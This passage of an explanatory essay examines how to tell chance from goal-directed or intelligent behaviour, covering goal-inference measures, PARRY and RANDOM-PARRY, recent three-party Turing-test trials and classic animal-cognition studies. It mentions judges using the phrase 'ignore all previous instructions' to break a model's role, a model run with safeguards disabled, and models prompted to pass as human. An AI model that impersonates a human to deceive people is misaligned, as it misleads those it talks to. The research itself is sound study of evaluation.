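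Suppose the evader chooses heads 60% of the time. A predictor who notices this will always choose heads and win 60% of the rounds, while one who tosses a coin will still win 50%. A tester can tell the two predictors apart only if the evader is predictable in some way, and a slight bias takes many rounds to reveal the difference. Here the tester would need about 194 rounds, as with the yes/no questions earlier, plus however many the attentive predictor needs to notice the bias. An evader who alternates between heads and tails makes the test shorter. Once the attentive predictor has seen the pattern, she wins every round, while a coin-tosser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten in a row.

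Exploiting a weakness is also risky because it can make a player predictable. If a predictor always chooses heads, an evader who notices can switch to tails and win every round. Against an opponent who may be setting a trap, tossing a coin can be wiser, as rolling a die was for the guard with four servers.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an intelligence test built on this game. The machine plays the predictor against sets of increasingly powerful programs, and its score is the highest set in which it can beat every opponent. They call the test "useless" when the players have a source of true randomness, since these players will win half their rounds in the long run. Random opponents are a serious problem because even a perfect predictor can't beat them. Testing a random machine is less of a problem, since it will never beat a whole set of opponents and so won't be mistaken for an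 intelligent one. But the test can underrate a machine that deliberately plays randomly to be safe.

They also discuss filling test environments with agents that did well in an earlier round of tests, and repeating this so that the agents gradually improve. This would make the test harder for many tasks, but less informative in matching pennies, where an attentive player has less of an advantage over one that flips a coin when opponents have fewer weaknesses.

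### Inferring the goal

So far the tester has known the goal. With an unfamiliar machine she has to infer the goal from behaviour, and some goal will always fit that behaviour. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce an irregular sequence of heads and tails. If somebody had wanted exactly that sequence, the result would score 30 bits of optimisation power, the same as 30 heads would score for somebody who wanted all heads.

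In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an agent's policy is not enough to determine what it wants. They explain a policy by combining a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any policy is compatible with a perfectly rational planner and a reward for doing exactly what that policy does. It is equally compatible with a perfectly irrational planner and the opposite reward, or with a planner that ignores rewards. Random behaviour is especially easy to explain as rational, because choosing at random is optimal if all actions are equally good.

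Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the right one, because the artificial explanations are about as simple as any that fit the policy. Each needs only a program for the policy and a few extra instructions. A more sensible explanation, in which a person wants to win at chess but sometimes blunders, need not be any shorter.

Their argument weakens claims about which goal an agent has more than claims that it is not behaving randomly. Yudkowsky had suggested testing the second kind of claim by checking whether mentioning a goal shortens the description of what happens. Specifying the sequence of coin tosses as a goal takes 30 bits, so it saves nothing. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a goal either, since "it always lands heads" is at least as short as "it always wants to land heads". But a short statement that Kasparov wants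 to win and is very good at chess helps to predict the results of hundreds of games.

### Agents, devices and random movers

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a similar idea into a calculation. It describes a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent that wants to win than by its long list of numerical settings, even though it only reacts to the board.

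In one demonstration, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The calculation starts with even odds between agent and device, then updates them after each move using Bayes' theorem. The agent description has an advantage because it has few details to fill in, while there are more than 10^14 possible rules for an error-free device.

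Neither description was designed for a triangle that moves at random. Suppose the balloons are in the corners of a large open room, and the triangle wanders around the middle for 96 moves. After each kind of move (up, down, left or right), it goes six times in each of the four directions. The basic formulas then favour an agent over a device by about 42,000 to 1. Two of the four directions always lead towards any given balloon, so the triangle looks like an agent that makes a mistake half the time, and a single error rate is enough to describe it. If we add a third hypothesis, that each direction has a probability of one quarter, it is favoured over the agent by about 8 to 1. Turing warned of this danger when he said that there might be other theories not yet suggested.

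MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid this problem by using random action as the zero point of their scale, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We can predict its moves by assuming that it wants the cheese, has whatever level of skill best fits its behaviour, and is otherwise as random as possible. Or we can give each direction a probability of one half. The score is the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that these two methods give to the mouse's actual moves:

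(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score is also the average evidence that each move provides against randomness. At a score of 0.19, a typical move multiplies the odds against randomness by about 1.2, so two dozen moves multiply them by about 100.

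MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniformly random policy scores zero for every possible goal. Their measure rules out the explanation that all actions are equally good, because such a goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than a coin toss. It doesn't rule out the perfectly irrational planner, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when performance is worse than random.

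The proof is about policies, but a tester has only a record of behaviour. If a random mouse happens to go left on its only run, the goal of going left fits perfectly. A tester who chooses the goal after seeing the record therefore has to check it against new runs. A low score also does not show that there was no goal, because the measure gives zero to someone who has worked out that the safest way to play matching pennies is to toss a fair coin.

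*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more radically that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how it emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The argument has some merit. Orseau and colleagues describe their own probabilities as subjective, and Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as we predict the parts of a machine, without mentioning goals. But the objection applies less to the comparison with chance, because observers who disagree about which goals to consider will still give a uniformly random policy a score of zero if they agree on the possible actions.

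### Poor performance and lack of effort

A machine may do little better than chance because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it is bad at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

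A score of 0 means that the model did no better than random action, and 1 means that it made full use of its abilities. In one task, the model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is inaccurate. With three blocks to choose from, a random choice gives an average height of 15 centimetres and a perfect choice gives 16.25. The researchers test separately how accurately the model measures. If that accuracy would allow an average of 16 centimetres but the model's towers average only 15.5, it scores 0.5.

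Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. Many could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when they also had to build a tower. Encouraging them to try harder helped only a little. These models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method.

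The method can't be used for a machine whose abilities are no better than chance, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Persistence is not a good substitute. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements each model took, but they point out that a language model can get stuck in a loop and repeat an action without purpose.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to rule out such habits by changing the task. It first checks what an agent can do in a grid, then rearranges the grid in ways that leave the task equally hard, and also gives the agent several goals at once. It combines these tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. An agent that has learnt a fixed route should do worse when the grid changes, while one that is pursuing the goal should do about as well as before. An agent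 that moves at random would too, so the tester still has to compare the agent's success with chance.

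## Experiments in which people judge who is human

The imitation game uses a human judge instead of a formula. The judge compares two conversations and decides, often by impression, which witness is the person. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University tested how well judges could do this when the machine's replies were unrelated to the questions.

### PARRY and RANDOM-PARRY

Kenneth Colby's group wrote PARRY to simulate a paranoid patient talking to a psychiatrist. Colby and Hilf (1972) describe how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* The program checked each message for signs of hostility, such as an insult or a threat, and for signs of kindness. It raised or lowered three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, then used these numbers, the message and the topic to choose a reply from lists of ready-made lines.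 If it recognised nothing in the message, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the topic or started a new one.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospital patient with a diagnosis of paranoia, using a teletype for both. There were only three patients, one of whom took part six times. The researchers wanted ordinary interviews, so they didn't tell the psychiatrists beforehand that one of the patients might be a program. To help PARRY, which handled small errors poorly, an assistant corrected the interviewers' spelling before their messages reached the program.

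The group then mailed pairs of transcripts, one with PARRY and one with a patient, to 100 psychiatrists selected at random from professional directories, and asked them which of the two was the machine. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Psychiatrists may know little about computers, so the group sent the same transcripts to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

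These results could mean that PARRY was a good imitation, or that the test was too easy. The group therefore made RANDOM-PARRY, which picked PARRY's lines at random, whatever the interviewer said. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the group posted the transcripts, again paired with interviews of patients, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who judged which interview was with the machine, 34 were right.

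| Machine | Judges | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY | Psychiatrists | 21 of 41 (51%) | 36% to 67% |
| PARRY | Computer scientists | 32 of 67 (48%) | 36% to 60% |
| RANDOM-PARRY | Psychiatrists | 34 of 69 (49%) | 37% to 61% |

(Colby's chapter *Validation* (1974) gives an interval of 39% to 63% for RANDOM-PARRY, but that fits the 35 wrong answers, not the 34 right ones.)

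The judges would have done about as well in all three cases by tossing a coin. Colby concluded in *Validation* that when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak". We can therefore learn very little about PARRY from its success on the machine question.

The experiment was small, however, and its results are compatible with psychiatrists being able to identify RANDOM-PARRY 60% of the time. They also don't show that the two programs were equally convincing, because the two-point difference in the psychiatrists' accuracy has a margin of error of about 19 points. All 69 answers depended on interviews by two psychiatrists, and other interviewers might have asked questions that exposed the machine.

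### What the psychiatrists noticed

Colby thought the machine question failed to capture most of what an expert reader could report. He and Hilf instead asked psychiatrists to rate each reply for particular symptoms (*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, 1973). Three ratings clearly separated RANDOM-PARRY from the patients: linguistic noncomprehension (failing to understand the interviewer), thought disorder and bizarreness. The table shows how many points higher, on average, each program was rated than the patients.

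| Rating | PARRY | RANDOM-PARRY |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic noncomprehension | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Thought disorder | 1.49 | 2.96 |
| Bizarreness | 1.19 | 2.50 |

None of the six differences is plausibly due to chance. PARRY also seemed angrier, more mistrustful and more suspicious than the patients, but less deluded. Its programmers could use these ratings to see what to improve, which they could not do with a judgement of whether PARRY was a machine.

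Colby and Hilf placed the patients at one end of a scale, RANDOM-PARRY at the other and PARRY in between. A direct comparison of the two programs supports this ordering for thought disorder and bizarreness. For linguistic noncomprehension, the difference was not statistically significant, even though only PARRY's replies depended on what the interviewer typed. This may be because only about 25 psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY on that scale, or because PARRY's comprehension was so poor that its replies were not much better than ones that ignored the question.

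The transcripts therefore contained evidence that RANDOM-PARRY was not a patient, and readers noticed it when the researchers asked about specific symptoms. But someone who notices an irrelevant reply can easily attribute it to mental illness. In one interview, a psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist called this a non sequitur and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

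Under Turing's factor principle, an irrelevant reply is strong evidence for a random machine only if the human witness would rarely give one. A judge who expects incoherence from a paranoid patient will treat it as weak evidence, even though real patients, according to the ratings, usually understood the question. In an earlier part of the research, the psychiatrists gave nearly all the interviews with non-paranoid patients a score of zero for paranoia, so they were not simply careless.

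A more basic objection is that the judges only read transcripts. They couldn't ask questions, and the interviewers had no reason to ask ones that would expose a machine. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews. RANDOM-PARRY would fail sooner, because an interviewer could ask it to type "blue" and then "green", and would probably know within a minute that it was a machine. The experiment is good evidence against tests in which judges read transcripts and expect the human to behave strangely, but much weaker evidence against Turing's game, in which the judge asks the questions.

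### ELIZA as a check on the judges

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of trials in which judges ask the questions. Their early trials used a simpler game, in which a judge talked to one witness and then said whether it was a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that judges took ELIZA, a 1960s program that responds to key words, for a person in 22% of games. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did slightly worse, at 20%. The best version of GPT-4 reached 49.7%, and real people reached 66%.

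Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, raised the rate at which judges called GPT-4 human to 54%, compared with 67% for people. They counted this as a pass. But judges in this version of the game can call every witness human, or none of them, so GPT-4's rate should be compared with the rate for people, not with 50%. Judges who couldn't distinguish the two would call both human equally often. These judges correctly identified 67% of the people and 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses, an average of 56.5%, which is a little better than the 50% expected from chance.

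In Turing's version, a judge compares a person and a machine and knows that there is one of each. Jones and Bergen (2026) used this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The researchers analysed 1,023 rounds.

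Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information about the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of a rather introverted young person who used slang and knew about internet culture. The table shows how often judges picked the machine rather than the real person as the human.

| Machine | Student judges | Online judges | Overall |
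|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check the judges, because judges who guessed at random would pick it as the human half the time. The actual judges picked it in only 23% of games, so the test could detect at least some machines. RANDOM-PARRY served the same purpose in Colby's research, but the judges there failed the check.

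Even so, the judges did poorly to choose ELIZA over a living person in nearly a quarter of games. If attentive judges always recognised ELIZA, the errors would mean that judges had guessed at random in about 46% of the games. The reasons judges gave suggest another explanation for some of the errors. One said that the witness was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. These judges were paying attention, but they expected machines to be polite and helpful, so they mistook an impolite, unhelpful program for a person.

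ELIZA's replies depend on words in the judge's messages, so it is not a random machine. The trial included no machine that ignored the conversation, so it did not measure how often judges would choose such a machine as the human.

### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. If they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have chosen it half the time, so it must have differed from the human witnesses in some way that judges noticed and misinterpreted. Anyone who knew this could have reversed each verdict and been right 73% of the time. Careless judging can't explain the result, because random guessing moves every score towards 50%.

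Jones and Bergen accept that a score this far from 50% might look like a failure to be indistinguishable. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. If two people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the time because of personality or manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. This explains well how a machine can beat real people, but it changes the claim from "judges can't tell them apart" to "judges find the machine more convincing". Jones and Bergen also suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

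Judges chose Llama 3.1, Meta's model, as the human 56% of the time. This is closer to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell it from a person, but the average combines two rather different results. The online judges chose it significantly more often than chance. The students chose it in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate between 36% and 55%. At 36%, they would be identifying the person 64% of the time, so although their result doesn't differ significantly from 50%, it isn't strong evidence that the true rate is close to 50%.

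The difference matters especially in small trials. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Of the judges' final verdicts in 36 games, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. If we leave out the undecided games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. The model met the criterion that the researchers had registered in advance, but the trial could easily have missed a real ability to detect the model.

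Even a weak machine could often pass a very small trial. Suppose a machine passes unless judges do significantly better than chance over ten games. By the usual 5% standard, they would need to identify the person in at least nine. Judges who are right 77% of the time, as they were against ELIZA, would do this in only about 29% of trials, so ELIZA would pass about seven trials in ten. A larger trial would be harder for the machine to pass, even if its conversations were just as convincing.

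The result can also depend on the pass mark. Turing forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, which *Who are you?* (2026) treats as separate from the test itself. If that were the pass mark, GPT-4.5 would pass without its persona, because judges correctly identified the person in 64% of those games. ELIZA would almost pass with the online judges, who were right in 73% of their games with it.

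### Longer conversations

The median five-minute game contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another trial with 15-minute games, in which the median conversation with each witness had 22 messages. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama 3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

The extra time didn't enable judges to identify the language models. GPT-5's score was only just significantly above 50%, and it is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's because both the model and the length of the game had changed. Within the longer trial, the number of messages also had no detectable effect on accuracy. This suggests that talking for longer helps little unless the judge asks better questions. A conversation lasting several hours might still reveal differences that 15 minutes didn't.

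### Captions, colours and eye movements

Judges might be better at recognising machines in tasks other than conversation. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, a judge saw one answer or conversation and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine. Half came from each, so a judge who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

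A 2025 version of their paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the human judges' results for each task. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67% | 46% | 56.5% |
| Giving a word association | 58% | 47% | 52.5% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 56.5% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
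| Naming three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Looking at a picture | 63% | 50% | 56.5% |

The judges did slightly better than chance in every task. In the three language tasks, they called more than half of the machines' answers human. These results combine strong and weak imitators, many of them now old. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o for all six tasks, the averages ranged from 44% to 56%.

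The picture-viewing task contained a close equivalent of RANDOM-PARRY. The researchers tracked people's eye movements as they viewed a picture, and had programs predict similar movements. In some trials they placed the same normal pattern of eye movements on different pictures, so the movements were unrelated to what the judge saw. Judges were right only 50% of the time in these trials, but they spotted the machine 82% of the time when the pattern was absurd, with one random point repeated over and over.

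This is probably because few people know what normal eye movements look like. People are much more used to judging replies in conversation. But both experiments suggest that judges can fail to notice that the output is completely unrelated to the input if it looks plausible and they don't know what to expect.

Zhang and colleagues also held live conversations, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a mobile app. Judges identified the machine every time, even when the researchers asked the human witnesses to imitate a machine. Yet people who had only read GPT-3.5's conversations often mistook it for a human. Asking questions seems to have helped a great deal, as critics of Colby's experiment would expect, but it wasn't the only difference. GPT-3.5's refusals sometimes included a statement that it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies may also have helped judges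 identify it.

The researchers then repeated the live test with a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled. Over 188 games, the judges made some mistakes, though they were more accurate when they exchanged more messages with the witnesses. The perfect score against GPT-3.5 was therefore partly due to that model's training as a well-behaved assistant.

### Machines as judges

Human judges may fail to distinguish two sets of answers that are quite different. To check for such differences, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into groups. For picture descriptions, a classifier correctly identified 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine answers without access to the pictures. In conversation, it correctly identified 65% of human sentences and 67% of machine sentences, given one sentence at a time. People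 identified only 47% of the machines, even though they could read whole conversations.

A chatbot called Blenderbot was the hardest system for people to detect in conversation, but the easiest for the classifier. Its sentences must have had some regular feature that people overlooked or took for a sign of humanity. This illustrates Murty and colleagues' point about pseudointelligence, that anyone who claims two things are indistinguishable has to say who or what is trying to distinguish them.

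The comparison favoured the classifiers, which had learnt from far more examples than the human judges had seen. When both had the same small number of examples, people did better on picture descriptions and worse on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversation. The classifiers were also slightly worse than people at recognising conversation from systems that were not in their training data, so a detector that works on current systems may fail on new ones.

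Language models can also act as judges without special training. ChatGPT was better than people at all three picture-based vision tasks, but nearly ten points worse at identifying who had written a description. It did poorly on conversations until the researchers gave it one labelled example, after which it recognised 59% of the people and 56% of the machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) provides a larger test, made from 557 pairs of conversations in Jones and Bergen's trial. Like Colby's psychiatrists, its AI judges can read the transcripts but cannot ask questions.

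*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This doesn't establish that the chatbots were guessing, since a judge that called everybody human would identify no machines and still be right about every person. To compare the chatbots' performance with chance, we also need to know how many machines there were and how often the chatbots mistook people for machines.

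### What judges pay attention to

In 61% of games, judges in Jones and Bergen's trial made small talk with the witnesses about things such as jobs and daily activities, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like those about sonnets and chess in Turing's paper, in only 12% of games.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could just tell. Results were similar in the earlier trial described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, where judges based 35% of decisions mainly on style and 27% on social and emotional traits. *A moral Turing test*, a set of experiments in which people read justifications of moral and other choices, found that length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced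 readers' guesses. Their accuracy was above chance but below 75%.

These cues have some use, but a random machine with a stock of well-written slang would also have the right style, and small talk might not expose it.

The most successful judges typed nonsense or used a known trick for making a language model drop its role, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who tried these methods may have been more skilful anyway, but the result makes sense because a person and a language model would probably react differently to such messages. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least successful, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both.

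Judges were also more accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Language models know far more than any one person, so ignorance has become a sign of being human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego statement about the research, Bergen said the models were winning because they made mistakes as a person would, much as Turing had expected.

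It is less clear whether people can learn to judge better. In Jones and Bergen's three-party trials, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues tested 33 AI experts on their language tasks and found that they were better than other people at recognising machines, though no better at recognising humans. Telling ordinary judges whether each of their answers was right produced small improvements that were not statistically significant. Longer training or rewards for correct answers might still improve accuracy.

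### What a pass is worth

The strongest evidence that these trials don't measure intelligence is that GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA got similarly low scores in Jones and Bergen's study. Judges chose GPT-4o as the human in 21% of games and ELIZA in 23%, even though GPT-4o can write computer programs and explain general relativity, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words into questions. A test of intelligence should separate the two, but a test of likeness to a human could score them about the same, because GPT-4o sounded like an AI system and ELIZA didn't sound distinctly like anything.

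Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its score from 36% to 73%, though the model was the same and could presumably reason equally well in both conditions. Jones and Bergen argue that instructions don't undermine the result, because every AI system needs some kind of programming and developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions. This is a fair defence of the claim that the model passed, but the people who wrote the persona deserve some of the credit, because they had to tell the model which character would convince people.

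Jones and Bergen also deny that a machine could win by superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That argument is less convincing. If judges rely on style, slang and typing errors may be what makes the machine seem more human than the person. The direct comparison makes the test stricter only if the judge compares things that matter.

Zhang and colleagues found little relation between how well systems imitated people and how well they scored on ordinary measures of performance. The captioning program GIT wrote better descriptions than BLIP by a standard measure, but BLIP imitated people better. They give the example of a picture in which a dog is mostly hidden. If people mistake the dog for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake imitates them better than one that correctly says "dog".

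Some critics want to stop using people as the standard altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that makes this case. According to the article, researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but the test's emphasis on human-like intelligence still influences how people think about more advanced AI.

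The imitation game still has an advantage over a fixed list of questions, which may have been in a model's training data. A judge can respond to what a witness has just said and pursue anything that seems wrong. Jones and Bergen make this argument for live questioning, and it is a good one. But in their own trial, most judges didn't use this freedom to test what the witnesses could do. Judges with some training and a reason to win would make better use of it. A scoring system that covered whether each reply fitted the question, as well as who was human, would also help.

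Such a trial should also include a machine like RANDOM-PARRY. Researchers could build one that replies with lines picked at random from those GPT-4.5 wrote in earlier games. The slang and typing errors would be as convincing as before, but the replies would be unrelated to the questions. If judges still chose this machine as the human nearly as often as they chose GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5's 73% would owe little to its ability to understand them. If the score fell sharply, we would know that judges do notice whether a witness is answering their questions, even when they explain their choice by saying they can just tell.

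## How animal studies separate chance, habit and insight

Researchers cannot ask a cat how it opened a door, the way a judge in the imitation game can question a witness, so they have to work out from its behaviour alone whether it acted by luck, out of habit or with understanding. To find out, they usually change the situation so that these explanations predict different behaviour.

### Morgan's canon and the puzzle box

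In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that an action should never be explained by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it, a rule researchers still call Morgan's canon. His terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony push his head between the railings in various places, lift the latch by accident and only slowly learn to go straight to it. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

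Visitors rarely see an animal's failures, and stories about clever pets leave them out. Thorndike (1911) complained in *Animal Intelligence* that dogs often get lost and nobody tells a scientific magazine, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a famous anecdote. Similarly, the best of a million coin-tossing machines looks clever when the other machines' results are left out.

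Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, replaced anecdotes with experiments, which he first published in 1898. He shut a hungry cat in a wooden box with food outside, and timed how long it took to get out. In one box, the door opened when the cat pulled a wire loop. Most cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until they happened to catch the loop. Thorndike then put the cat back and timed it again.

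Cat number 12 took 160 seconds to escape from a box that opened when it hit a loop. Its next three escapes took 30, 90 and 60 seconds, and none of the last nine of its 24 trials took more than 10. Luck alone can't explain this improvement, because the cat's 11 longest times all fell in the first 12 trials. If it had been equally likely to hit the loop by accident every time, that would happen only about once in 200,000 cases.

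Thorndike thought the gradual fall in the cats' escape times also ruled out reasoning. On his account, the pleasure of escaping "stamped in" the movement that had worked, and the useless movements slowly died out. If a cat had suddenly understood the box, its times would have dropped sharply and stayed low. He made an exception for simple, obvious movements, which a cat might learn from a single success without reasoning.

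Two other results support Thorndike. One box opened whenever the cat licked itself. Licking has no sensible connection with opening a door, yet cats learnt to lick themselves as soon as they were put inside. Another box had a thumb latch like those on garden gates. The naturalist George Romanes had argued that cats that opened such latches must have a definite idea of how doors work. Thorndike tested eight cats, and all of them pressed the latch down in their struggles. Five got out, and three of these eventually attacked the latch as soon as he put them in. The other two escaped several times but later failed, which is hard to explain if they had worked out what to do.

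The evidence against reasoning is weaker than the evidence against luck. In at least one box, the string ran outside where the cat couldn't see it, so the cat had little to reason about. Thorndike's times also included the time a cat needed to settle down and perfect its movements, so they could fall gradually even if the cat understood the box, just as a person who understands a new corkscrew may still get faster with practice.

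### Clever Hans

A high score can mislead as much as a good anecdote. In Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to read, do addition and name musical notes, and he answered correctly for several people besides his owner. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Pfungst compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the solution with its answers when nobody present did.

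To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. To test reading, an experimenter held up a card that only Hans could see.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 correct | 8% of 49 correct |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

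Someone who guesses sums correctly about one time in ten would get about three out of 31 right, and would get 29 or more right less than once in 10^26 sets of 31. Hans's successes were therefore not luck, and his taps depended on something in front of him other than the sum.

Pfungst next found that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. When Hans wore large blinders and could not see the questioner, he was right in 6% of 35 tests. When he could see the questioner despite the blinders, he was right in 89% of 56. After asking a question, people leant forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped.

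Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. Asked to add 3 and 4, the horse tapped 14 if Pfungst kept still until the fourteenth tap. The questioner also caused Hans's apparent second thoughts. If the questioner moved his head slightly late, Hans stopped with his hoof in the air, and spectators thought the horse had caught himself about to make a mistake.

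Von Osten was not cheating. He believed that Hans could hear questions spoken silently in the mind, and tested this by blocking the sound. Hans was wrong in 19 of 20 tests when von Osten thought the horse couldn't hear him, and right in all 28 when he thought it could. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans often answered correctly even when he supposedly couldn't hear anything. Von Osten's expectations had apparently affected his movements, and so produced evidence for his theory. Experimenters now often guard against this by keeping the answer from whoever handles the animal.

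Machine-learning researchers call a system a "Clever Hans" predictor when it succeeds by using an irrelevant clue. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that recognised horses in photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures it had learnt from carried a photographer's tag in the corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the program no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the program called the car a horse. Pfungst had likewise produced Hans's answers by supplying the clue.

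### Sudden solutions

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler believed he had found in chimpanzees the kind of evidence of reasoning that Thorndike had described. Köhler's *The Mentality of Apes*, which appeared in English in 1925, describes work he first reported in 1917. He hung a banana out of reach and left a wooden box a few metres away. Six chimpanzees jumped for the fruit without success. One of them, Sultan, paced up and down, stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the banana, climbed up and tore the fruit down. The solution came about five minutes into the test and took only a few seconds.

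Köhler distinguished real solutions, which he said showed insight, from solutions assembled by chance. If an animal moves at random and success reinforces the useful movements, those movements are as unrelated to one another as successive numbers at roulette. In a real solution, he argued, the whole sequence appears at once and fits the layout of the scene. Since an animal can't respond to a layout it can't see, he usually kept everything it needed in view.

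Köhler's apes did sometimes proceed by chance. When one box was too low, they quickly thought of putting another on top. But they had hardly any idea how to balance it, so they turned and tipped it until it happened to stay up, and sometimes pulled a stable box out of place. This contrast within the same animal is better evidence for Köhler's distinction between chance and insight than a sudden success alone.

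In a less clear case, the chimpanzee Sultan spent more than an hour failing to reach a banana with two bamboo rods, even after Köhler put a finger in the end of one as a hint. Left with his keeper, Sultan played with the rods until he happened to hold them in line, then pushed one into the other and ran to fetch the fruit. Köhler accepted that an accident had helped, but thought it more important that Sultan then rejoined the rods whenever they came apart. Later, when Köhler gave him a tube blocked at both ends, Sultan looked at the ends and put it down without trying to join it to the other.

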